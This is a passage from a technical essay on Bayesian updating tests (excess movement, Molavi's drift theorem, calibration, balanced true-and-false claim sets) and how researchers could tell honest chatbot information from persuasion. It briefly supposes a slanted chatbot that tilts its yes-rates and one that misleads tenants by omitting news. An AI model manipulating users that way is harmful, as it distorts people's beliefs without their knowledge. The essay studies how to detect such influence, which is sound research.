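Some of the movement in any set of reported beliefs comes from careless reporting. Suppose a person's real belief is p but her answer is p plus a random error that averages zero. If today's error is positive, tomorrow's answer will probably be lower, and the data will show a reversal that didn't happen in her real belief. If the errors are independent from one answer to the next, they add 2σ² to the expected excess movement of each change, where σ² is the variance of the error in the earlier answer. The errors don't affect the expected mean drift, because they average out, but they always raise expected excess movement.

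Small errors have a small effect. In a simulation with 20 signals, Augenblick and Rabin add noise so that someone whose belief is 0.5 gives answers within a band of a given width 95% of the time. A band 10 points wide raises the ratio from 1 to 1.022, and one 20 points wide raises it to 1.084. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% has almost no effect, and rounding to the nearest 10% raises the ratio to 1.094. The size and even the direction of the rounding effect change with the accuracy of the signals.

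Reporting error could explain all of the forecasters' excess movement only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 points for someone whose real belief is 50%. She would have to report less than 37% or more than 63% about a third of the time. Augenblick and Rabin find this implausible, and it probably is for people who chose when to revise a forecast. Errors that large are more plausible for someone who moves a slider once before and once after chatting to a bot. Augenblick and Rabin add that if a person's actual belief fluctuates at random by that much, she should fail the test.

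### Weak evidence and strong evidence

A ratio near 1 can also hide offsetting errors. Betfair's prices move too much early in a match and too little near the end. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, trace this pattern to the strength of the evidence. People usually know which way news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far, so they adjust by a middling amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence.

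In the first of three experiments, 500 people recruited online considered two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. The computer picked a deck at random and showed them one card from it, and they stated the probability that the card came from each deck. The experimenters changed the mix of suits to vary how accurately the card's suit signaled the deck, from barely above 50% to about 95%. Earlier experiments with a single signal of this kind had never used an accuracy below 60%, and had mostly found underreaction.

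At the weakest levels, participants behaved as if the card were more than twice as informative as it was. At the strongest, they behaved as if it were about two-thirds as informative. The switch came at an accuracy of 64%. If strength is the absolute value of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, then the fitted curve is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

On this curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves her to about 56.5%, and one that should move her from 50% to 90% moves her only to about 83%.

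Everyone in this experiment started at 0.5, so the excess movement, (b − a)(1 − 2a), was zero for every possible answer. Augenblick and colleagues could see the errors only because they had built the decks and knew the right answers. A follow-up with another 500 people added priors of 1/4 and 1/3 and found the same pattern, with the switch at 68%.

Because the card-deck tasks somewhat resembled a maths exam, the third experiment used basketball. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, read descriptions of a game in progress and estimated each team's chance of winning after every made or missed shot. The experimenters took the correct answers from a win-probability calculator built on past games. A basket is weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events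 less than two-thirds of it.

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) offers a related explanation, in which people first simplify the problem by focusing on whatever stands out and then process the information imprecisely. Its model also predicts overreaction when signals are noisy or the environment is complex.

Nobody knows the right answers in a real market, so Augenblick and colleagues need the movement test there. They use more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They use the time left until the outcome is known as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence, since today's news is much more informative about tomorrow's share prices than about prices in three months. In both markets, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when the outcome is still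 far off. For the options, this lasts until about two weeks before expiry, after which movement is equal to or less than the fall in uncertainty.

In an earlier version of the paper, which describes over 4 million option prices, Augenblick and colleagues regress average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. For Bayesians, the line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but the estimated intercept is above 0 and the slope is below 1. Option prices also reflect traders' dislike of risk, so they are weaker evidence about beliefs than the experiments are.

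This pattern makes it harder to interpret excess movement as a sign of influence. Because of how people handle evidence, an honest assistant would tend to produce positive excess movement if it gave users many weak hints, and negative excess movement if it gave them a few decisive facts. To attribute excess movement to the assistant, a researcher would have to compare the assistant with another source that supplies information of similar strength.

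### What the researcher has to collect

The test requires at least two beliefs from the same person about the same yes-or-no question. When researchers estimate mean drift, they can replace missing priors with answers from a control group that responds only once. They can't do that for this test, because its formula multiplies each person's change in belief by a number that depends on that person's starting belief.

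The beliefs must also be probabilities. If people instead report an expected value, such as a forecast of next year's inflation rate, no amount of movement can rule out Bayesian updating unless the researcher also knows how uncertain they were. A Bayesian's forecast could swing repeatedly between 1% and 5% if, before each swing, she saw a small chance of a much larger move in the opposite direction.

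The researcher can miss some of the beliefs in between without harming the test, as long as the times of measurement are fixed in advance. Skipping a report amounts to treating two signals as one, and the theorem holds for any signals. If people choose when to report, the researcher needs to add the question's outcome (0 or 1) to the end of each history. Augenblick and Rabin did this for the forecasters. Leaving the outcomes out would have raised the ratio from 1.20 to 1.32.

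Finally, the beliefs have to move enough for the test to be reliable. If a sample contains thousands of the gaffe-prone politician's quiet days and no gaffes, the observer's belief moves slightly in the same direction every day, and an ordinary significance test will wrongly classify the observer as irrational. After simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of belief changes, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the squared changes in the whole dataset add up to at least 3. Reaching that total takes 300 conversations if a typical one changes a user's belief by 10 percentage points, or 7,500 if it changes the belief by 2.

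## Molavi's theorem: Bayesian users whose beliefs all rise

People who don't know how often each signal arrives can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still fail the tests for mean drift and excess movement. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) gives an example in which every belief rises.

A large group of people all give H a probability of 0.5. After receiving information, a quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain that H is true. The average posterior is 0.95, so the mean drift is 0.45, and everyone has become more confident.

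If these people had thought that only the two signals that arrived were possible, they could not be Bayesians, because no weighted average of 0.8 and 1 equals 0.5. Each would have known in advance that her confidence would rise. But they may have thought that a third, discouraging signal was also possible, even though it never came. The table gives one set of expectations that would make their beliefs consistent with Bayesian updating. Its second and third columns show Molavi's joint probabilities, which are the probabilities a person assigned beforehand to each signal arriving with H true and with H false.

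| Signal | And H true | And H false | Expected frequency | Posterior | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Conclusive | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Discouraging | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0 | 0 |

Every posterior here follows from Bayes' rule. For example, the posterior after the encouraging signal is 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8. The "H true" column adds up to the prior of 0.5. Weighted by the expected frequencies, the posteriors also average 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, so nobody expected her belief to rise or fall on average.

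Imagine tenants with a prior of 0.5 who ask a chatbot whether their landlords may keep their deposits. Each tenant thinks there is a 44% chance that the chatbot will find some fact that settles the matter in her favour. It never does, and every tenant ends up more inclined to think that her landlord is in the right. A researcher who measures beliefs can fill in the last two columns of the table. The other numbers exist only in the tenants' heads, and different numbers would fit the data equally well. (Molavi presents his table as the output of the recipe in his proof, but that recipe actually gives expected frequencies of about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47.)

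### The drift identity

Let e(s) be the frequency with which a person expects the signal s, f(s) the frequency with which it really occurs, and q(s) her posterior after receiving it. For a Bayesian,

prior = Σ e(s) × q(s)

mean posterior = Σ f(s) × q(s)

mean drift = Σ [f(s) − e(s)] × q(s)

The first line is the martingale property, which holds under her subjective distribution. The second is the average a researcher calculates from data drawn from the true distribution. Subtracting the first from the second gives the drift identity. In Molavi's example, the encouraging signal contributes (0.25 − 0.3125) × 0.8 = −0.05 and the conclusive one contributes (0.75 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.50, which add up to the observed 0.45.

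The discouraging signal contributes nothing to this sum only because the posterior after it would have been 0. The true and expected frequencies both add up to 1, so we can subtract the prior from every posterior without changing the total. The encouraging signal then contributes −0.02, the surplus of conclusive signals contributes 0.25, and the absence of the discouraging signal contributes 0.22, almost half of the drift.

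The identity also applies to the doubter from the first section, whose prior was 0.2 and who expected a "yes" 32% of the time. If she hears "yes" 80% of the time, her mean drift is 0.48 × (0.50 − 0.059), or about 0.21, which is the rise the tenancy lawyer foresaw. When users differ, each has her own expected frequencies and posteriors, and the researcher observes the average of their drifts, in which some users' mistakes can offset others'.

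A nonzero mean drift is therefore evidence that people are not updating by Bayes' rule or that they have a misspecified model, meaning a mistaken account of how their signals arise. A misspecified model can itself leave people open to influence. If tenants wrongly trust a chatbot to mention bad news for the landlord, it can mislead them by leaving that news out. But their beliefs would change in exactly the same way if every landlord were in the right and there were no such news to mention, a case discussed in the next section. They would also change in this way if the tenants had no expectations and simply believed whatever they read.

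Although the researcher can't see the expected frequencies, she can calculate a lower bound on their error. The sum of f(s) − e(s) over all the signals that arrive more often than people expected is the share of probability they put on the wrong signals. Posteriors lie between 0 and 1, so moving that share between signals can't change the mean posterior by more than the share itself. If the mean posterior drifts by 0.45, people must have misplaced at least 45% of their probability. In Molavi's table they misplace 50%.

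It is easy to excuse a small drift on these grounds, but not a large one. If the doubter hears "yes" 36.5% of the time instead of the 32% she expected, her mean drift is 2 percentage points. In the earlier example of 500 people measured twice, the standard error was about 1 point, so a researcher could barely detect this drift. Yet few users could estimate to within 5 points how often a chatbot will say "yes".

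### What the theorem rules out

Molavi counts people as Bayesian if they have some subjective distribution over combinations of facts and signals, give a positive probability to every signal that actually occurs, and update on it by Bayes' rule. They may otherwise expect whatever they like. In the 2024 version of the paper, he proves that a prior and a distribution of posteriors are consistent with this definition if and only if the mean posterior is "uniformly absolutely continuous" with respect to the prior. This means that there is a single number c such that, for every event E,

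mean posterior probability of E ≤ c × prior probability of E

On average, people may come to think an event two or a thousand times as likely as before, as long as the same upper limit on this multiple applies to every event. An event with a prior of zero must therefore keep a mean posterior of zero.

When there are finitely many possibilities, that is the only restriction. If people give every possibility a nonzero prior, setting c to 1 divided by the smallest prior satisfies the condition, whatever the posteriors are. For a yes-or-no question, only people who start at exactly 0 or 1 and then move can violate it. Even their answers are poor evidence of a violation if they used a slider, where 0 may mean "less than half a percent".

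In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) restates the condition as a requirement that the prior contain a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. In the example, the prior of 0.5 is a mixture of 0.95, with a weight of about 0.53, and 0, with a weight of about 0.47. The 0 is the belief people would have held after the bad news, and 0.47 is the probability they gave to receiving it. With a yes-or-no question, a researcher can explain any drift by inventing missing news of this kind, as long as people didn't start out certain.

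In this version, the grain condition is sufficient for consistency with Bayesian updating, and a variant based on partitions is both necessary and sufficient. The distinction doesn't matter when there are finitely many possibilities, because the grain condition then only requires that people never revive a possibility they had ruled out, which no Bayesian can do. If people also have correct expectations about their signals, the condition becomes Bayes plausibility again.

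The theorem rules out more when a quantity has no upper limit, because the average posterior can't have heavier tails than the prior. Suppose people estimate how many weeks a landlord will take to return a deposit. Before a conversation, they think the chance that it will take more than n weeks is 1 in 2ⁿ. Afterwards, their average estimate is 1 in n + 1. The chance of a wait of more than 10 weeks grows 93-fold, and the chance of more than 20 weeks grows about 50,000-fold. This ratio increases without limit as n grows, so no ceiling c exists and these people are not Bayesian under any model. But to show this, a researcher would have to measure prior probabilities of one in a million and smaller, which no survey can do reliably.

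Molavi's other assumptions make it easier for the researcher to reject Bayesian updating. Everyone has the same prior, receives an independent signal from the same source, and reacts to a given signal in the same way. The researcher observes the beliefs of a very large group without error, and knows how often each signal occurs and how people respond to it. She still can't reject Bayesian updating, and having less information would make it even harder to reject. Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of updating is observationally equivalent to Bayesian updating with a mistaken model of the signals.

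This definition of a Bayesian is arguably too generous. Someone who keeps expecting a chatbot to disprove her view 44% of the time, when it never does, may be coherent without being reasonable. Molavi allows any expectations because, following the statistician Leonard Savage, he treats probabilities as purely subjective and judges people only on how they update. To make the test more powerful, a researcher has to limit which expectations are allowed or measure the ones people have.

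### Limiting what people may expect

The strictest limit requires people to know the true frequency of every signal, which restores the martingale property even if they don't know how strong the signals are as evidence. Suppose a user with a prior of 0.5 thinks that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, but it answers at random. She expects "yes" half the time and gets it half the time, so her belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2 equally often. The mean drift is zero, although every change is unwarranted.

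Some errors in reasoning also remain hidden. Suppose the doubter makes every change in her belief 40% larger than Bayes' rule requires. She goes to 0.62 after a "yes", instead of 0.50, and to about 0.002 after a "no", instead of 0.059. She hears "yes" 32% of the time, so her average posterior is still 0.2. Her excess movement over the one conversation also averages zero. The overreaction in the previous section caused drift because it applied to the odds, which made the changes in probability lopsided. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) classifies common updating errors by whether a Bayesian with accurate expectations about her own future beliefs could produce them. Such a Bayesian could produce the doubter's overreaction but not partisan bias, which slants beliefs towards one side and so changes their mean. So if users know the frequencies, a test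 of mean drift will miss some symmetrical errors but will catch the one-sided slant a persuader would want.

A weaker requirement is that people know which signals are possible but not how common each one is. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that every laboratory test of a theory of belief also tests what the participants imagine the experiment to be. If they may imagine anything, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including apparent overconfidence and a refusal to change one's mind. Standard updating becomes testable if the protocol restricts what participants can imagine, for instance by generating the information during the experiment.

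If people expect exactly the signals that can occur, the prior must lie inside the convex hull of the posteriors, the set of their weighted averages. For a yes-or-no question, the prior must therefore lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless nobody's belief changes. Molavi's example fails this condition because the prior of 0.5 lies below both posteriors, 0.8 and 1, and a signal that people expected but that never occurs can no longer explain the difference.

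Someone who gives her prior too little weight can fail in the same way. Suppose a doubter uses the square root of her prior odds, as in the earlier table of errors, and consults a chatbot that is right only 60% of the time. Her belief rises from 0.2 to 0.43 after a "yes" and to 0.25 after a "no", so it rises in both cases. Bohren and Hauser note that such updating can still be Bayesian if the person's real prior differs from the one attributed to her. If the doubter reported 0.2 but really believed 1/3, both of her posteriors would be correct.

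But the convex-hull condition is too weak to detect most persuaders. Suppose 999 users go from 0.5 to 0.9 and one goes from 0.5 to 0.1. The prior lies between the two posteriors, so the condition holds. These users could be Bayesians who expected encouragement and discouragement to be equally common. The condition would hold even if the one user whose belief fell had misread the scale.

The condition is stricter when a question has more possible answers than the source has signals. Suppose a landlord may be entitled to all of the deposit, part of it or none, and a tenant gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One signal would move her to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the only other signal would move her to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. No expected signal frequencies would make these updates Bayesian, even though each probability rises after one signal and falls after the other. The average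 for "all" is 0.4 only if she expects the first signal with probability 0.6, and the average for "part" is then 0.32 instead of 0.3.

### Asking people to forecast their own beliefs

A researcher can ask people what they expect instead of assuming it. Bohren and Hauser study a person's updating rule, which gives her posterior after each signal, and her belief forecast, the probability she assigns beforehand to each posterior. They prove that one mistaken model of the signals can account for both if and only if the forecast averages to the prior and the posteriors she thinks possible are the ones that can actually arise. They call the second condition "no unexpected beliefs".

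In the previous section, neither test could distinguish someone who overreacts to a chatbot from a Bayesian who overrates its accuracy, but a forecast made before the conversation can. The doubter who overreacted in that section raised her belief from 0.2 to 0.80 after a "yes" and lowered it to 0.015 after a "no". The table gives three forecasts she might have made beforehand.

| Her forecast | Average of the forecast | What follows |
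|---|---|---|
| 24% chance of 0.80, 76% chance of 0.015 | 0.20 | She may be a Bayesian with a mistaken model |
| 32% chance of 0.80, 68% chance of 0.015 | 0.27 | She isn't a Bayesian, because she foresees her own rise |
| 32% chance of 0.50, 68% chance of 0.059 | 0.20 | She isn't a Bayesian, because she reaches beliefs that she thought impossible |

With the forecast in the first row, the researcher can also recover the mistaken model. Bohren and Hauser prove that it is unique, apart from differences between signals that lead to the same posterior. For a signal s that leads to the posterior q,

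P(s | H), as she sees it = q × forecast probability of q / prior

This is Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for constructing a signal, with the person's forecast in place of the true frequency. For a "yes" it gives 0.80 × 0.235 / 0.2 = 0.94, the overrated accuracy from the previous section. The error also explains her drift. She expects "yes" 23.5% of the time but hears it 32%, so her average belief rises by 0.085 × 0.785, or about 0.07, by the drift identity.

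Bohren and Hauser distinguish retrospective bias, a mistake in interpreting information after it arrives, from prospective bias, a mistake in anticipating one's future beliefs. A misspecified model can contain both, and apart from Bohren and Hauser's two conditions, we can infer little about one from the other. Someone who interprets answers too optimistically need not expect to become more optimistic.

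The requirement of no unexpected beliefs formally excludes Molavi's example, in which people expect a posterior of 0 that never occurs. But it would allow the same example if the discouraging signal reached one person in a million, a rate that no realistic sample could distinguish from zero. The requirement also rules out little in an open-ended conversation, after which a user's posterior could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sensible user will give some probability to every part of that range, so almost no posterior will be unexpected. The averaging condition is then the main test of whether she is Bayesian.

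### What a study of chatbot users could arrange

A researcher who runs her own chatbot could restrict it to a few fixed answers and tell participants how often it gives each one. If they believed her, they would know the frequencies, and both the martingale property and the convex-hull condition would be fair tests. But the restricted chatbot would no longer be the product that people use. A deployed assistant writes a different answer for every user, so nobody can list its possible signals, let alone know their frequencies.

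It might be enough to tell users, before measuring their priors, how often earlier users with similar views became more confident and by how much. A Bayesian who accepts these figures, and sees no reason to think her case is different, could reasonably raise her confidence at once, because what persuaded the others was probably good evidence. She could also reasonably decide that the chatbot says the same thing to everyone and discount its answer. In either case, she should expect no further drift. If users who were given the figures drifted as much as those who weren't, a mistaken idea of how often the chatbot encourages people would be a less convincing explanation for the drift. Some users might have ignored the figures, though, so the researcher would need to check that they had understood and believed them.

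Forecasts are the easiest of these additions to make. To check the averaging condition, a researcher only needs to also ask users before the conversation how confident they expect to be at the end. To apply the drift identity, she needs the whole forecast, which she could collect by asking users to divide 100 points among ranges of belief. Bohren and Hauser refer to existing methods for collecting such forecasts.

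Many people will probably repeat their prior when asked for a forecast, and so pass the averaging test without having thought about it. Others may forecast badly even though they handle evidence well. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) in which participants learned from their own past behaviour on a task. The participants interpreted the information without bias but underestimated how much they would learn. Asking for a forecast might also make users more guarded during the conversation, so the researcher should ask only a random half and compare the drift in the two halves.

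Even with a good forecast, the researcher can't tell whether the chatbot did anything wrong. If the tenants say beforehand that they have a 44% chance of hearing something decisive against the landlord, and none of them hears it, she knows which expectation failed. She would then have to read the leases and inspection reports to find out whether any such evidence existed.

Researchers can't collect forecasts for conversations that have already happened. If they have only beliefs from before and after, Molavi's theorem applies in full, and they can't conclude from even a large drift that the users reasoned badly.

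## Many users, one question: why honest information also shifts the average

Molavi's tenants all became more inclined to think their landlords were in the right, and perhaps the landlords were. Honest answers move people towards the truth, so if a researcher asks everyone about something true, the average belief in it should rise, even when users know exactly how reliable the chatbot is.

Suppose 1,000 tenants ask whether the law caps deposits at five weeks' rent. Each gives this a prior of 0.5 and gets a separate answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, as they all know. The law does contain the cap. About 800 tenants hear "yes" and go to 0.8, and about 200 hear "no" and go to 0.2, so

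mean posterior = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The mean posterior is 0.68, a drift of 0.18 from the prior of 0.5. If there were no cap, the mean posterior would be 0.32. Each tenant initially gives these two cases equal probability, and the two means average to 0.5, as the martingale property requires. But the researcher observes only one case, so recruiting more tenants only makes her surer that the mean is 0.68. With 1,000 tenants, the drift is already about 24 standard errors from zero.

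The drift identity gives the same figure, because the tenants expected to hear "yes" half the time and heard it 80% of the time. Their model of the chatbot is still correct, and a person who doesn't know the law has no reason to expect a different rate. Everyone's uncertainty about the same fact is therefore a third possible explanation for drift, besides faulty updating and a misspecified model.

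### The size of the shift

A researcher can ask about many claims instead of one. Among the claims to which users give the prior p, let t be the share that are true. Let the source answer "yes" with probability a when a claim is true and b when it is false, and assume that users know both numbers. Then

"yes" rate that users expect = p × a + (1 − p) × b

"yes" rate that occurs = t × a + (1 − t) × b

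difference = (t − p) × (a − b)

With two signals, any surplus of "yes" answers is an equal shortage of "no" answers, so the drift identity becomes

mean drift = (t − p) × (a − b) × (posterior after "yes" − posterior after "no")

For the deposit cap, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The product of the last two factors is the fraction of her uncertainty, p(1 − p), that a user expects the answer to remove. For a user at 0.5, either answer reduces uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, a fall of 36%. Honest answers that remove 36% of users' uncertainty therefore close 36% of the gap between their prior and the true frequency. Stated this way, the result holds for any number of signals.

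The table applies the formula to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

| Users' prior | Uncertainty removed | Drift if every claim is false | Drift if half are true | Drift if every claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | −0.053 | +0.079 | +0.212 |
| 0.5 | 36% | −0.180 | 0 | +0.180 |
| 0.9 | 17% | −0.152 | −0.067 | +0.017 |

The drift is zero whenever t equals p. Users therefore have to be calibrated, meaning that 20% of the claims they give a probability of 0.2 must be true, and likewise for every other level of belief. If they are, the researcher can compare a chatbot group with a control group without knowing anyone's prior. But being right on average isn't enough. Suppose half of the users start at 0.5 and half at 0.9, and 70% of the claims are true in both groups. The mean prior equals the truth rate, but the first group's mean belief rises by 0.072 and the second's falls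 by 0.034, so the overall mean rises by about 0.02.

Calibration also depends on which claims are on the list. People whose probabilities are accurate for everyday questions will assign probabilities that are too high to a list of popular misconceptions. An honest chatbot will then lower their average belief in those claims, as it should for false conspiracy theories.

The last column of the table is always positive. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove this for any number of possible truths. If we average a Bayesian's probability for the true state over the signals that the true state produces, the result is never below her prior, and it equals her prior only if the signals are uninformative. None of the many economists and statisticians Francetich and Kreps asked knew this, although the statistician I. J. Good had published a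 theorem in 1965 that quickly implies it and had credited the idea to Turing.

In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded so that it shows a five one time in five. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her first throw will not be a five, which would lower her probability that the die is loaded to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%, so the average after one throw is 10.06%. Most people in Alice's position would therefore move away from the truth, while their average would move towards it.

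The drift continues after the first conversation. Hart and Rinott (2022) note in *Posterior Probabilities* that every further observation raises the average probability of the truth. If the tenants asked the chatbot their question repeatedly and its errors were independent, their mean belief in the cap would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83. A researcher who didn't know the law could easily mistake this rise for a slow persuasion campaign.

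### What an onlooker expects

When a claim is still in dispute, an onlooker can replace t in the formula with her own probability to get the change she expects in someone else's belief. If her probability is 0.7 and a user's is 0.5, she expects the 80%-accurate chatbot to raise the user's by 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. Someone who knows the truth, like the tenancy lawyer who foresaw the doubter's rise, is the extreme case, with a probability of 0 or 1.

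Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version. Anne and Bob have different priors and know each other's, and Bob is about to receive a signal. Anne expects the signal to move Bob's estimate, on average, towards her prior but not past it, and she expects a more informative source to move it further. (One source is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the truth could reproduce the second's signals by scrambling the first's.) Bob likewise expects information to move Anne's estimate towards his prior. Both therefore expect to disagree less, and each expects most of the change to come from the other.

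For a yes-or-no claim, the theorem needs no further conditions. When there are more possible answers, they must lie on a scale, such as the share of the deposit that a landlord may keep, and two ordering conditions apply:

- Anne's and Bob's priors must have a likelihood-ratio order. If Bob is the one with the higher estimate, the ratio of his probability to Anne's must never fall as we go up the scale.
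- The signals must have the monotone likelihood-ratio property. It must be possible to rank them so that a higher signal always favours higher answers over lower ones, compared with a lower signal.

An example adapted from Kartik and colleagues shows what happens without the second condition. A tenant thinks there is a 2% chance that her landlord is entitled to keep nothing, a 49% chance that he can keep half and a 49% chance that he can keep everything. The lawyer knows that he is entitled to nothing. An assistant truthfully tells the tenant that "half" is wrong. She is now 96% sure that he can keep everything, and her estimate of his share rises from 0.74 to 0.96, away from the truth. This signal is more likely at both ends of the scale than in the middle, so the signals cannot be ranked to meet the condition. Her probability for the correct answer has still doubled, from 2% to 4%, as Francetich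 and Kreps's result requires.

Honest evidence can lower the average probability a person gives to a true claim if the claim can be true in more than one way. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Hart and Rinott (2020) give an example that we can again apply to deposits. A landlord may be entitled to nothing, to something because of damage, or to something because of unpaid rent, and the tenant considers these equally likely. She therefore gives "something" a probability of 0.667. One signal would raise this to 0.769 and another would lower it to 0.545. The first arrives with probability 3/4 if there is damage but only 1/2 if there is unpaid rent. If the truth is unpaid rent, her average posterior for "something" is 0.657, slightly below her prior. Averaged over damage and unpaid rent, it is 0.685, which is above her prior. A researcher who relies on drift towards the truth therefore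 needs a range of true claims, because a single claim may be an exception.

### Asking people to predict other people's beliefs

Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people have the expectations the theory describes. They recruited about 600 Americans online and used 12 factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of keratin or that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. In the first six rounds, each participant gave a prior for a statement, saw a signal with a known accuracy of 65% or 90%, and gave a posterior.

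The next six rounds differed between three treatments of about 200 people each. The first treatment continued as before. In the second, participants learned an earlier participant's prior and signal and predicted that participant's posterior. In the third, they learned the prior that a group of earlier participants had all reported and the accuracy of the signals, but not the signals themselves, and predicted the group's average posterior. Participants had a one in five chance of being eligible for a $10 bonus, which depended on the accuracy of one of their answers.

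The martingale property implies that participants in the third treatment who shared the group's prior should have predicted no change. Agranov and Detkova counted priors within 5 percentage points of each other as shared. These participants' average prediction did not differ significantly from the group's prior for the 65% signals, but it differed by about 5 points for the 90% signals (p = 0.03).

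Agranov and Detkova regard this as strong support for the martingale property, but the median prediction fits the property better than the mean does. A regression line fitted to the median has a slope of 0.93, close to the 1 that the property implies. An ordinary regression, fitted to the mean, has a slope of 0.78 and an intercept of 16 points. On that line, people predict that a group at 20% will end at about 32% and a group at 90% at about 86%. Agranov and Detkova attribute the difference to the ends of the scale, which cut off errors in one direction. Even so, a slope test, which regresses change in belief on prior belief, would give −0.22 for these predictions, more than four standard errors from zero.

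When participants' priors differed from the group's, they expected the group to move towards their own view, as the theorem implies. The average expected move was 12 points for the 65% signals and 17 for the 90% signals. A 65%-accurate signal can remove at most 9% of a Bayesian's uncertainty, so it should never close a gap by more than 9 points, even if one person is certain a statement is true and the other nearly certain it is false. Accuracy should also have mattered far more than it did. If the group was at 50% and the participant at 90%, the expected move should be about 4 points for the weaker signal and 26 for the stronger. Participants expected accuracy to make a clear difference only when the priors were more than 40 points apart, and they expected none for the three politically charged statements.

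The second treatment helps explain this. Participants predicted posteriors that varied too little with the evidence. When the Bayesian posterior was 10 points higher, their predictions were only about 4 points higher, while people's actual posteriors were about 6 points higher.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that people who report 0 or 1, the only possible violators of Molavi's condition, are really certain. Among participants who reported certainty and then saw a contradictory signal, the median belief in their original view fell to 80% and the mean to 63%. Their updated beliefs weren't significantly different from those of people who had started between 90% and 99%. Some participants were offered a choice between a safe $10 and a bet that paid $11 if one of their certain answers was right, and about three-quarters of them chose the bet. Agranov and Detkova take this as consistent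 with real certainty, but the bet has a higher expected payoff than the safe $10 for anyone who is more than 91% sure.

A researcher trying to detect influence cannot treat other people's predictions as a neutral baseline. If she asks a panel how far an honest chatbot should move users' beliefs, the panelists' own views will affect their answer. If she is convinced that a claim is false, she will also be inclined to find an honest rise in belief in it suspicious.

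### Choosing the questions

A better remedy is to ask about many independent claims, some true and some false. We can test this by comparing the honest chatbot with a slanted one that says "yes" to 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while users still think it is right 80% of the time whether a claim is true or false. All users start at 0.5.

| Chatbot | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Half the claims true | Three-quarters true |
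|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Slanted | +0.24 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.165 |

The true claims alone don't reveal the slant, because an honest chatbot known to be right 85% of the time would also produce a drift of about 0.24 on them. The balanced set does reveal it, but the researcher has to get the balance right, because the honest chatbot produces the same drift of 0.09 if three-quarters of the claims are true.

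For users who don't start at 0.5, an equal number of true and false claims is the wrong balance. Doubters at 0.2 would rise by 0.079 on such a set with the honest chatbot. If they are calibrated for claims as they normally meet them, 20% of which are true, the researcher can weight her results to match, giving the true claims a total weight of 0.2 and the false ones 0.8:

0.2 × 0.212 − 0.8 × 0.053 = 0

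If she has measured users' priors, she can do this separately for each prior p, weighting the average change in belief by p for true claims and by 1 − p for false ones. The honest chatbot's drift then disappears even if users are badly calibrated. She still needs to know which claims are true, and users still need to know how accurate the chatbot is.

Weighting the set correctly does not remove errors in updating. Agranov and Detkova estimate that their participants gave both their priors and the signals about half the proper weight (α = 0.55 and β = 0.46 in the earlier formula for updating errors). Doubters who updated this way would move from 0.2 to an average of 0.28 on the correctly weighted set, even though the chatbot is honest. Believers at 0.8 would fall by the same amount, so the set should attract as many believers as doubters for these shifts to cancel.

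The precision of the test depends mainly on the number of questions. If the chatbot gives every user the same answer to a question, everyone who starts at 0.5 moves up or down by 0.3 together, so a thousand users give the researcher little more information than one. On a balanced set, the standard error for the honest chatbot is then 0.24 divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 4 questions it is 0.12, too large to detect the slanted chatbot's drift of 0.09, but with 64 it falls to 0.03, which is small enough to detect the drift.

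Researchers already use sets that mix true and false claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had people research two randomly chosen political issues out of four, with either a chatbot or a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that, in these trials with 2,858 participants, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by about as much with chatbots as with internet search. According to AISI, this happened on all four issues, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. Participants rated their agreement on a 7-point scale, not as a probability, so the formula predicts only the direction of the changes. Beliefs did move in the direction that honest information would produce. If the trials had used only the true statements, researchers might have reported that the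 same chatbots were persuaders.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, gave 67 people two real and two fabricated news items in each session and had them discuss the items with a chatbot. Before the study, they ran the system on 55 items and removed the 6 that it misjudged. This made sense for their purpose, which was to test whether people learned to spot fakes on their own. In a test for influence, removing those items could hide the slant being measured, since the system might have erred mostly by calling fabricated items real.

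### Shared causes and self-chosen questions

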